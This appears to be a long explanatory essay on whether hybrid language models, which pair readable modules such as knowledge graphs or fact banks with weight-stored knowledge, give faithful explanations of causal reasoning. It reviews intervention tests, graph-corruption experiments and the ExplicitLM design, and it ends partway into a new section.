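# Combining explicit and implicit modules in language models: whether it makes causal reasoning explainable

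## What explicit and implicit modules are, and the argument for combining them

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing and stores what it learns in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Such a model can correctly answer that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody can find that fact written as a statement anywhere in the weights.

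One response is to join the weights to a second part that people can read, such as a table of facts or a program that does the causal calculation. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, proposed "explicit and implicit causal modules". The causal modules they described were mainly software for causal analysis that a model could call or write itself. Part of their argument was that people have more reason to trust a system that states its assumptions and shows each step from them to its conclusion. Their assessment of what models could do dates from March 2023 and is now out of date, but the argument about trust does not depend on it.

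### How a language model arrives at an answer

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. That list is the first version of the token's hidden state, the numbers by which the network represents its input at a given position and layer. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, each layer has two blocks. The attention block gathers information from other positions up to the current one, so that the hidden state at "is" in "The capital of Poland is" can take in something from "Poland". The feed-forward block works on one position at a time: it compares the hidden state with many learned patterns and adds a learned list of numbers for each pattern that matches. *A Geometric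 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole update in one line:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "Warsaw", with a logit of 4, and "Krakow", with a logit of 2, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

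The model computes the high score for "Warsaw" by adding up contributions from many layers, not by looking up a fact, and it uses the same weights for many other sentences. Implicit knowledge here means whatever a model has learned and stores across its weights, with no entry that a person can look up.

The spread is uneven, though. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts in language models as stored in a "distributed but partially localizable form". For example, recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris depends disproportionately on a few feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT find where a fact is likely stored and change the weights there, so that the model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium".

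Editing a fact in a model's weights is still not like changing one line in a table. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited facts in three models and then searched for a small set of the edited weights that they could switch off to undo the edits. For each model and editing method, switching off a single set, mostly 10% or less of the edited layer, made the model prefer the original fact again in 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search. In those cases, the edit had suppressed the original fact without erasing it. This may also be why edits affect related facts in the wrong way. *ALOE* (2026) lists the known failures of current editors: changing one fact about a person disturbs other facts about the same person, and facts that follow from the new one do not change with it.

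### Explicit modules and hybrid models

An explicit module is a separate part of a system whose contents or steps are in a form people can read. A hybrid model answers with both an explicit module and implicit knowledge. Researchers have built the explicit part in quite different ways:

- A knowledge graph, which is a network of facts such as "Warsaw – capital of – Poland", can supply facts to a question-answering model.
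- A bank of readable facts can sit inside the network itself, where the layers draw on it.
- A layer of named concepts can stand just before the output, as in the language model Steerling-8B.
- A checklist or a reasoning trace is text that the model writes before its answer.
- A formal solver can take over the causal calculation once the model has put the question into symbols.
- Separate modules inside a network can each have the job of representing one causal mechanism.

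Two other lines of work are relevant to the same problem but don't add a module. Causal abstraction tests whether an ordinary network already contains the steps of a causal calculation. The other line of work studies the causal explanations that models generate in plain words.

### The four premises

The usual argument for hybrids is that the explicit module is readable and the model uses it, so reading the module explains the answer. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue this way in *ExplicitLM*, attributing the opacity of ordinary models to implicit storage and proposing a readable memory as the remedy. The full argument needs four premises.

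1. People can read the module. This fails if a concept's label does not fit what the concept responds to, or if the entries are plain text but so numerous that nobody could follow which ones mattered.
2. The answer depends on the module. This fails if training has left the network ignoring it, so that the answer would be the same whatever happened to the module.
3. The answer depends on the module's content, and not on its mere presence or shape. This fails if any text of the same length or layout would have had the same effect.
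4. Little of weight bypasses the module. A bypass is a route from input to answer that does not go through the explicit module. The premise fails if the module settles some detail while the weights settle the substance.

We can conclude that reading the module explains the answer only if all four conditions hold, and a system can easily satisfy three of them and fail the other. Some bypass is harmless. For example, a fact table contains no grammar, so the weights have to turn its entries into sentences. Bypass is a problem only if it can change which answer the system gives.

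The premise about content is the easiest to overlook, since it seems natural that if adding a text changes the answer, the text's meaning caused the change. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models prompts that began with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. In one variant, they put a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question. For Pythia 2.8B, 128 tokens of this unrelated text raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, the same text lowered the share. If the paragraph added to Pythia's prompt had been relevant to the question, an experimenter who saw the same rise would have attributed it to the paragraph's content.

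### Why agreement is not enough

In a hypothetical example, a hybrid model has a table of 100 facts, and its weights have learned the same facts from ordinary text. When someone asks about all 100 facts, every answer matches the table. This doesn't show whether the answers came from the table or the weights, because both hold the same facts. The experimenter then changes every entry in the table, so that it lists Krakow as the capital of Poland, for example, and asks the questions again. The model gives the edited answer 5 times and the original answer 95 times.

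The table was readable, and it agreed perfectly with the answers. It was still no guide to where 95 of them came from.

Changing the entries while leaving the question and the weights alone is an intervention, which means changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed to see what depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* makes this precise using the example of a gas grill. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes, such as flame = gas level × igniter. To intervene on the flame, we replace that equation with flame = 1, leave every other equation unchanged, and work out whether the meat cooks.

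The standard notation for setting the table's entry M to a value m is do(M = m). If Y is the answer, P(Y = y | M = m) is the probability of answer y when the entry happens to be m, and P(Y = y | do(M = m)) is the probability of y when someone sets the entry to m. In the invented example, the answer matches the entry 100% of the time under observation and 5% of the time under intervention.

The table entry is a candidate mediator, an intermediate step through which an input affects the answer. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of research on the insides of language models, measure a mediator's influence by its indirect effect. The experimenter chooses a score, such as the logit of "Warsaw", runs the model normally on an input x, runs it again on the same input with the mediator set to some other value m′, and subtracts:

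indirect effect = score(M = m | X = x) − score(do(M = m′) | X = x)

If the logit of "Warsaw" falls only from 4 to 3.9 when the entry becomes "Krakow", the indirect effect is 0.1 and the entry had almost no influence on the answer. Mueller and colleagues point out that which components appear important depends on whether m′ is a value taken from another input, a constant such as zero, or the original value with added noise.

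Blanking the table is a weaker test than editing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Billy and Suzy, who throw rocks at a window at the same moment. Either rock is enough to break the window, so it would still break without Suzy's throw, though her rock was surely a cause. Similarly, when a table and a set of weights hold the same fact, someone can delete the table's entry for Poland and still get the answer Warsaw, but the entry may have contributed while it was there. One remedy is to look for the smallest set of causes that would have to change together to change the outcome, which here is both copies of the fact. Editing instead makes the two sources disagree and shows which one determines the answer. This doesn't quite measure what each contributed while they agreed, but a person who wants to rely on the table mainly needs to know whether it controls the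 answer.

### What real models do when the sources disagree

Researchers have run this experiment on real systems, usually with a passage of text in place of the table. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage recording that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the United States had fought. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, to rule out inability to read the passage as the reason for ignoring the edit. Their memorization ratio is the number of old answers divided by the total number of old and new answers, which would be 0.95 in the invented example. A model trained on one standard set of questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time.

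Recent models follow the text far more readily in some situations. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five of them a single false sentence followed by a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Many of the questions were obscure (Claude got only 52% right from memory), which makes models more likely to follow a document, but both models still gave the false answer 98.7% of the time for the most popular third of the subjects. The overall rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the models answered from memory before seeing the contradicting sentence. When told to use their own knowledge instead of the document, the five models gave the false answer between 6% and 71% of the time.

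Even the wording of a question can affect whether a model answers from an explicit source or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question, with the false statement unchanged, could shift a model's share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. A test showing that a model depends on an explicit source therefore supports that claim only for wordings and instructions like the ones it covered.

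### Measuring what goes round the module

Editing shows whether the module matters. To find out what else matters, the experimenter holds the module still and changes the input. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, illustrates the idea with discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect hiring by way of qualifications, but the courts ask whether it affects hiring with everything else the same. That remaining influence is the direct effect. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines one version of it, the controlled direct effect, as the difference that changing the input from x′ to x makes to the average outcome while the mediator stays at m:

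direct effect at m = average Y under do(M = m, X = x) − average Y under do(M = m, X = x′)

A bypass is a direct effect in this sense. In a hybrid with a fact table, an experimenter could fix the retrieved entry at "Warsaw" and change the question from Poland's capital to Hungary's. If the answer becomes "Budapest", the question affected it by a route other than the entry.

The size of a bypass can depend on the value at which the experimenter holds the module. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. The drug has a direct effect on recovery if aspirin is held at a working dose, but none if it is held at zero. Weights and modules can interact in the same way, so measuring at one setting may miss a bypass that appears at another.

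### Two questions about a causal answer

"Explaining causal reasoning" conflates two questions that need different evidence. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks whether a minor spine injury will cause numbness in the shoulder. If the model answers yes, someone may ask why it gave that answer, which experiments on the model can help answer, or whether such injuries do cause numbness, which requires evidence about patients. Both questions involve counterfactuals, statements of what would have happened had something been different. The first concerns what the model would have answered if its table had held a different entry, and the second concerns whether the shoulder would have gone numb without the injury.

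A language model can make a correct causal claim without doing any causal inference, for example by reproducing a true sentence about nerves from its training text. A solver can also calculate without error from a causal graph (a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects) and still give a false answer because one arrow points the wrong way. A reader could trace exactly how the solver reached that false answer.

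A readable module can help with both questions, which favors hybrids. A doctor who sees a wrong arrow can object to it without knowing anything about neural networks. But the tests above are still needed to determine whether the model's answer came from that arrow.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, two qualities people often conflate when they call an explanation good. A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the model's answer. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

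Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but every highlight would misreport what the model had relied on. Whether an answer is correct does not show whether its explanation is faithful either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give a wrong answer and faithfully explain how it got there, and that a convincing explanation can leave out what mattered.

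This confusion is especially likely with hybrids, because readability makes an explanation plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a designer's claim that a model is interpretable by construction should face the same tests as explanations added afterwards. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails.

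Later evidence is consistent with models' explanations being faithful to a degree. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' own explanations helped other models predict their behavior. For the best performers, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, so they are informative, but about two thirds of the errors remained. There is no settled way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

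A common indirect test of an explanation is to delete the words it cites and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may fill the gap using information stored in its weights, and that it may behave oddly because the text is damaged. An explicit module such as a table allows a better test, because the experimenter can replace an entry with another well-formed one. If the answer really comes from the table, the experimenter can predict the new answer in advance.

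## Knowledge graphs attached to question-answering models

A knowledge graph is a natural choice for the explicit module because anyone can read its entries. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers built several systems that attached a knowledge graph to a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life and elementary science. Current systems use graphs differently, but the older ones are useful to study because other researchers corrupted their graphs and measured the effect on the answers.

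### How the systems worked

The graph was usually ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts. Each fact is a triple, such as (ice, HasProperty, cold), which links two concepts by a relation. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, described a typical system. It takes a question with one of the possible answers and goes through five steps:

1. **Link the text to the graph.** The system matches words in the question and answer to concepts in ConceptNet. A question about what sort of pain comes from sitting too close to the TV yields "sitting" and "pain", but also "sort", which is useless. Words like "not" have no effect at this step, so the system sometimes chose the opposite of the right answer.
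2. **Pull out a small graph.** The system finds paths of up to three links between question concepts and answer concepts. It scores each path by multiplying plausibility scores for its triples and drops the low scorers, which leaves about two-thirds of the paths.
3. **Encode the graph.** One network adjusts each concept's list of numbers using those of its neighbors. Another reads each path link by link and turns it into a list of numbers.
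4. **Weigh the paths.** An attention mechanism gives each path a weight and adds the paths together in those proportions.
5. **Merge and score.** The system combines the result with a language model's encoding of the text, and a small network turns the combination into a plausibility score. The answer with the highest score wins.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, designed a network called MHGRN that handles them without listing each one. Its last step is:

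score = MLP(s ⊕ g)

Here s is the encoding of the text, g is the encoding of the graph, ⊕ joins them end to end, and MLP is a small neural network. Because s reaches the score without going through the graph, the network could learn to rely almost entirely on s.

Adding a knowledge graph often improved accuracy only slightly. On CommonsenseQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions with five options each, Lin and colleagues raised the accuracy of the language model BERT-Large from 55.8% to 57.2% by adding a graph. With a stronger model, RoBERTa, and a different batch of questions, the graph raised accuracy only from 77.47% to 77.56%.

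### The claim that paths show the reasoning

Lin and colleagues argued that the attention weights make the system transparent and its inferences trustworthy, because a user can look up the paths with the highest weights. Feng and colleagues gave the example of a question about a child sitting at a desk. The path goes from "child" to "classroom" by the relation AtLocation, then to "schoolroom" by the relation Synonym, and is supposed to be the evidence for the answer "schoolroom".

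MHGRN's equations give a reason for doubt. The weight of a path depends on the text, the relations along the path and whether its two ends come from the question or the answer. The path passes on the encoding of "child", transformed according to the two relations. The concept in the middle, "classroom", affects neither the weight nor what the path passes on, so that layer of the network would compute the same thing if another concept with the same two relations replaced it. "Classroom" only makes the path exist, though a reader will probably take it to be the crucial step.

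### Corrupting the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether such systems use their graphs as people would. They trained MHGRN and a simpler path-based model, the relation network or RN, on the original ConceptNet. They then froze both models, corrupted the whole graph and tested again. This is an intervention on the module with the weights held fixed. There were five kinds of corruption:

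- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of randomly chosen pairs of triples.
- Relation replacement gives each triple the least plausible relation available, so that a child might no longer be at a classroom but be made of one.
- Edge rewiring keeps the relation but links the first concept to an unrelated one.
- Edge deletion removes all but ten triples from the entire graph.
- Trained replacement also changes relations, but a program learns which implausible relations to choose so that the model's accuracy stays high.

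To check that the graphs had changed, they used three measures of similarity. To compare meaning, they had a separate model rate how likely each triple was to belong in the original graph, then averaged the ratings. The original scored about 0.94 and the trained replacement between 0.25 and 0.32. To compare structure, they measured how many links each concept had and how densely its neighbors were linked to each other. If d is the distance between the original and corrupted figures, the similarity is 1/(1 + d), so identical graphs score 1. Every corrupted graph scored below 0.01 for links and below 0.16 for density. The measure of meaning can mislead by itself. After deletion it was still above 0.92, because the ten remaining triples were true.

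The table gives accuracy in percent on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The last row comes from a further check in which the graph's encoding was replaced with zeros.

| Graph | RN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | RN, OpenBookQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
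| Relation swapping | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relation replacement | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Edge rewiring | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Edge deletion | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Trained replacement | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Zeros | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, every corrupted graph kept most or all of the gain over the model without a graph. With RN, two of them scored slightly higher than the original graph. I would give little weight to that half-point lead, since retraining similar models can change their accuracy on this test by a point or more. The lack of any real loss is more important. On CommonsenseQA, however, the four simple corruptions eliminated the gain, while the trained replacement kept about half of it.

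### Is this only robustness to noise?

Raman and colleagues suggest that these models may be good at finding the useful facts in a messy graph. If a model gets its advantage from the true facts that remain, the advantage should disappear as those facts run out. We can check this by comparing the model's performance with and without a graph.

On OpenBookQA, the advantage remained even with only ten triples left in ConceptNet. Almost no question can have had a relevant fact, yet RN still scored 4.8 points higher than the model without a graph, so robustness can't explain the difference. MHGRN kept 4.4 points of its 6-point advantage even when zeros replaced the graph's encoding. That much must come from how training with a graph attached changed the model, not from anything it looked up when answering. The corrupted graphs did somewhat better than zeros, so they contributed something, but after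 deletion that can hardly have been facts.

On CommonsenseQA, swapping relations was enough to remove the models' whole gain from the graph, so their answers depended on it. The trained replacement of relations suggests that the answers didn't depend on what the relations mean to people. The program that chose the new relations received a reward when the model's answers moved closer to the correct ones, so it could search for labels that made no sense to a reader but still moved the model toward the correct answer. In one corrupted path, NotDesires replaced Antonym as the link between "print" and "handwritten".

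These comparisons all use overall accuracy. A model can reach the same accuracy with two graphs but get different questions right with each, so someone who wants to explain a single answer would have to compare the answers question by question.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's highest-weighted paths for questions it had answered correctly. On a 0-to-1 scale, paths from the original graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, and they also rated paths for wrong options, which are likely to look irrelevant. Still, these explanations seem to be implausible as well as unfaithful.

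### Counting links

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated what the graph networks were doing if they weren't following facts. They pruned three of the networks to find out which parts they could remove without losing accuracy. They could remove the encodings of individual concepts, but it was much harder to remove the information about relation types and about whether a concept came from the question or the answer.

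"GNN is a Counter?" replaces the graph network with a simple counter that has about 3,000 parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN, the best earlier system. The counter gives each link a value between 0 and 1 that depends only on the relation and the roles of the two concepts. It sums these values across the graph and adds the total to a score from the text. On CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa scored 68.7% without a graph, 73.4% with QA-GNN and 74.5% with the counter. On OpenBookQA, the scores were 64.8%, 67.8% and 70.3%. Even a hand-made tally of how often each kind of link occurred, fed to a small network, reached 74.1% on CommonsenseQA.

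The graph therefore added almost six points on CommonsenseQA, but the counter responds to how many links of each kind connect the question to the answer, so it cannot distinguish "ice" from "lemon". Matching QA-GNN's accuracy doesn't prove that QA-GNN also counts links, though the pruning results make it likely that it does something similar. Raman and colleagues found a related pattern in RippleNet, a film recommender. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 91.3 without a graph and 97.5 with one. Swapping the relations made no difference, while rewiring the links reduced the score to 93.4. RippleNet evidently used which items were linked but not what the links meant.

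The counter is also a better explicit module than the systems it replaced. Its final score is a plain sum, so a user can see exactly how much the graph added and which links contributed. But this explanation is less satisfying than a path of facts. For example, the model chose "schoolroom" partly because that answer had more links of the favored kinds.

### Training with the wrong facts

Other systems mix facts into the text encoding instead of scoring paths. ERNIE, for example, finds the entities mentioned in a sentence and merges their knowledge-graph encodings with the encodings of the words. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared matched facts with randomly chosen ones in ERNIE and four similar systems, across 12 datasets. Unlike Raman and colleagues, they used the random facts during training as well as testing, so their experiment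 shows whether a system needs true facts to get the benefit, not whether a system trained on true facts relies on them.

ERNIE did about as well with random facts or noise as with matched facts. On Open Entity, a test of classifying entities by type, its F1 score was 75.33 with matched facts, 75.37 with random facts and 75.07 with random noise. (F1 combines the share of the system's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds.) BERT with nothing injected scored 73.56, although that figure comes from an earlier paper, not a new run. Fu and colleagues suggest that the system treats the facts as noise, and that a little noise during training can help a network generalize.

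The content of the facts did matter in one case, when they replaced the large graph with a small, cleaned-up one that gave only an entity's type and broader category, such as "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal". On FewRel, a test of identifying how two entities are related, the model scored 87.34 with matched facts, 83.43 with random facts and 84.89 with no facts. The difference between matched and random facts tended to shrink as they added more facts per sentence. A short list of relevant entries therefore seems more likely to affect the answer through its content, and it is also easier for people to read.

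### ExCAR and causal questions

*ExCAR* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to questions about whether one event causes another, which none of the systems above deals with specifically. It searches a large graph of causes and effects for intermediate events. If the question were whether heavy rain led to a road closure, it might find a flood in between. It treats each link as a logical rule, such as "if there is heavy rain, there is a flood", and learns how probable each rule is in context. It then uses the chain of rules to judge whether the first event causes the second.

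This is closer to a causal explanation than a ConceptNet path is, because each link states that one event brings about the next, and an expert can dispute it. Du and colleagues had people evaluate the explanations, with encouraging results, but such evaluations measure whether a chain is plausible. Showing that it is faithful would require replacing the flood with an irrelevant event and checking whether the model's judgment changed.

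A more recent method makes the answer depend on the graph by definition. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025), a language model tries to place an event in a graph by predicting which other events are its causes and effects, and the event counts as likely if it fits. But the model makes these predictions using whatever is stored in its weights, so the reasoning that nobody can read now happens earlier, when the event is placed in the graph.

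### Graph retrieval with current models

Most current systems have no special network for encoding the graph. *LSP-RAG* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the system starts from the entities in the question, collects nearby triples and puts them in the language model's prompt as evidence. In other methods, including *UltRAG* (2026), a model turns the question into a formal query, which a separate component runs on the graph.

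Recent papers still claim that knowledge graphs make a model's reasoning transparent. The survey *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) presents explicit relations as necessary for reliable and interpretable reasoning. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), the prompt restricts the model to the triples in the graph, which is supposed to expose its reasoning path. One such path runs from the pianist Dag Achatz through *Symphonic Dances* and *West Side Story* to the answer, *Romeo and Juliet*.

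The results from 2020 don't transfer directly to these systems. A current model reads triples as ordinary text, and Jeripity Venkata's experiments showed that such models usually follow a supplied sentence even when it contradicts what they learned in training. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) found that false facts in the source documents can enter the graph and lead to wrong answers. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports that most methods become unreliable when a fact on the path is missing, and that a stronger language model does not by itself fix this. So the answers can depend on what the graph contains, which is an improvement on the older systems.

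These models don't depend completely on the graph, however. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) uses the graph to penalize reasoning that it doesn't support. Such reasoning becomes less probable than it would usually be for the model, but it stays possible unless the penalty is infinite. Li and Song also stress that reasoning that agrees with the graph agrees only with the recorded evidence, which may be false.

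Designers also don't want the system to depend completely on the graph. *UltRAG* starts from the idea that a good system should withstand errors in both the model and the graph, and *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) modifies a graph system and its prompt to reduce the harm from inaccurate content. But when a system ignores a false triple, it must get its answer from somewhere else, often the model's weights. This may make the answers more accurate while making the displayed path a less reliable guide to how the system reached them.

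Researchers have started to examine the separate stages. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that in several popular systems, mistakes in building or searching the graph stay hidden until they cause a wrong answer. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) deletes triples needed for the answer, at rates of 20% and 40%, and uses the language model alone as a baseline. It also checks whether a source passage supports each fact that a system fills in, since a guess can be correct without evidence.

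*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) explains individual answers to medical questions by deleting parts of the graph information given to the model. The system finds the shortest path between the entities in a question, turns it into sentences and gives these to the model as context. It then removes one concept, one link or one whole triple at a time and records whether the answer changes. Out of 128 examples from a set of medical entrance exams, removing triples had the most effect in 57, concepts in 41 and links in 30. These counts show only which kind of removal mattered most, not how often removing a triple changed the answer or how often the graph mattered at all. The paper also gives no accuracy figure for the model without the graph.

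The worked example from Balanos and colleagues also shows how a deletion can mislead. The question asks how to classify the condition of a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid and then to underdeveloped lungs. The correct answer is "a sequence", a chain of abnormalities that follows from one initial defect. The retrieved path linked the lung condition to the lack of fluid through persistent pulmonary hypertension, and the model wrongly answered "an association". The model switched to "a sequence" when they removed the hypertension from the middle of the path, or removed the label of the second link, but went back to "an association" when they removed the entire second triple.

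The system's explanation to the user was that persistent pulmonary hypertension was the most important condition for answering the question, but nothing in the path concerns the difference between a sequence and an association. Both removals that changed the answer left an incomplete statement, while the removal that didn't change it left a complete triple. This fits the objection from Herrewijnen and colleagues that a model may be reacting to damaged text. Putting another disease in the middle of the path, and separately running the model with no path, would show whether the hypertension affected the answer.

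## A bank of readable facts inside the network

When a system puts graph facts in a prompt, the model can still answer from its weights instead. Another design builds the fact store into the network. ExplicitLM, which Yu and colleagues introduced in November 2025, stores every entry as a string of tokens, so anyone can turn it back into words.

### How ExplicitLM finds an entry

ExplicitLM has a memory bank of a million entries, shared by all its layers. Each entry holds up to 16 tokens, enough for "The Eiffel Tower stands 324 meters tall". By default, 20% of the entries are facts that stay frozen during training. Training gradually rewrites the other 80%, which Yu and colleagues intend for patterns of grammar and association.

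Each entry has a key, a list of numbers that works like an address. The network produces a query, another list of numbers, and looks for keys that resemble it. Comparing the query with a million keys at every layer would be slow, so the system builds each key by joining one of 1,000 first halves to one of 1,000 second halves. It also splits the query in two, so it needs only 2,000 comparisons to find a short list of candidates.

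The second stage picks one entry from the short list. For each candidate *i*, the system computes the cosine similarity cs, which is close to 1 when the query and the key point in nearly the same direction. It then calculates:

p_i = exp((cs_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((cs_j + g_j) / τ)

This is the softmax function with two additions. The random number g makes the network try different entries during training. The temperature τ controls how strongly the formula favors the best match. Without the random numbers, if two candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the better one gets 88% of the weight when τ is 0.1 and 55% when τ is 1.

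The network uses only the entry with the highest p. This is a problem for training, which works by small adjustments, because a small change in similarity usually doesn't change which entry is chosen. So when training adjusts the query, it treats the choice as a blend of all the candidates, weighted by p. This technique is called Gumbel-Softmax selection.

A person can read the entry the network selected, but the reason for the selection lies in the query and the keys, which are just numbers.

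### Are the learned entries readable?

The frozen facts are clearly readable. The learned entries are less certain to be, because a tokenizer can turn any sequence of token numbers into text, even a random one. Training rewards the network for predicting the next token, fetching entries that resemble the query and keeping the candidates different from one another, but not for learning entries that make sense to a person.

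Yu and colleagues don't show any learned entries as text, and they assign to these entries the kind of knowledge they say is hard to state explicitly. So most of the bank may be implicit knowledge in the form of tokens. Accuracy was usually best with 40% of the entries frozen, which still leaves 600,000 learned ones.

Paraphrasing a learned entry would be a good way to test whether it works through its meaning. If it does, the network should do about as well with the paraphrase. If the paraphrase has a different effect, people who read the entry are probably misunderstanding what it does.

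### What the results show about use

Yu and colleagues compared ExplicitLM with an ordinary transformer on three tasks. In object prediction, the model sees the first two parts of a fact and has to pick the third over five wrong options. In relation reasoning, it has to identify how two entities are related, and in fact verification, it has to judge whether a statement is true. The table gives accuracy in percent for two amounts of training data.

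| Task | Training samples | No memory bank | ExplicitLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object prediction | 10,000 | 7.86 | 28.42 |
| Object prediction | 100,000 | 56.80 | 80.94 |
| Relation reasoning | 10,000 | 38.27 | 70.02 |
| Relation reasoning | 100,000 | 91.91 | 92.73 |
| Fact verification | 10,000 | 61.71 | 66.03 |
| Fact verification | 100,000 | 88.92 | 89.75 |

The test questions came from the frozen entries, which the researchers kept out of the training data. ExplicitLM's 24-point lead in object prediction is therefore evidence that it gets facts from the bank. The evidence would be stronger with a control that had the same architecture but a bank of irrelevant text, because some of the graph systems kept most of their advantage after losing their facts. Still, extra components alone are unlikely to produce such a large gain on the one task that directly tests what the entries contain.

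On the other two tasks, the bank added less than a point at 100,000 samples. The ordinary transformer did well without the facts, presumably because general patterns are often enough to guess how a person and a city are related. ExplicitLM can presumably make the same guesses from its weights, and so largely bypass the bank on these tasks.

The second piece of evidence is the hit rate on relation reasoning, which is the share of questions for which at least one layer retrieved a relevant entry. Depending on the amount of training data, the rate was 65% to 71% for questions that ExplicitLM answered correctly and 21% to 37% for those it got wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that successful retrieval directly contributes to performance, but question difficulty could produce the same correlation. A question about a famous city may be easy to match to an entry and also easy to answer from the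 weights.

The hit rates are also informative about the bypass, because they show that the model trained on 100,000 samples could usually answer correctly without a relevant entry. At that size, 71% of correct answers and 23% of wrong ones had a hit. Combined with the overall accuracy of 92.73%, this implies that ExplicitLM was right about 98% of the time with a hit and 83% of the time without one. At 10,000 samples, it was right about 88% of the time with a hit and 46% without one.

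Yu and colleagues also replaced the top retrieved candidate at two layers with the entry most relevant to the correct answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.11 points, so which entry the network receives makes some difference. The small gain could mean either that the network had usually retrieved a good entry already or that it didn't rely much on the entry.

The object prediction results suggest that the model's limited reliance on the entry is at least part of the explanation. At 100,000 samples, the ideal entry raised accuracy from 79.12% to 81.00%. The model still got 19% of the questions wrong with the most relevant entry, so the weights or the entries at other layers must have overridden it. The average gain across tasks also fell from 2.66 points at 50,000 samples to 1.46 at 100,000. Yu and colleagues suggest that more training helps the model compensate for poor retrieval.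 This improves accuracy, but it also means the entry explains less of the answer.

### The missing test

All of these experiments use true entries, which may match facts already stored in the weights. The missing test is to make an entry false, such as the one for Poland's capital, and check whether the answer changes to match it, as in the earlier example of the 100-fact table. In ExplicitLM, every layer that retrieves the entry would need to receive the new version. An answer that matched neither version would suggest that the edit had merely disrupted the network.

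Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is to edit an unrelated entry, which should change nothing. The other is to replace the Polish entry with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which would show how often the model falls back on its weights.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

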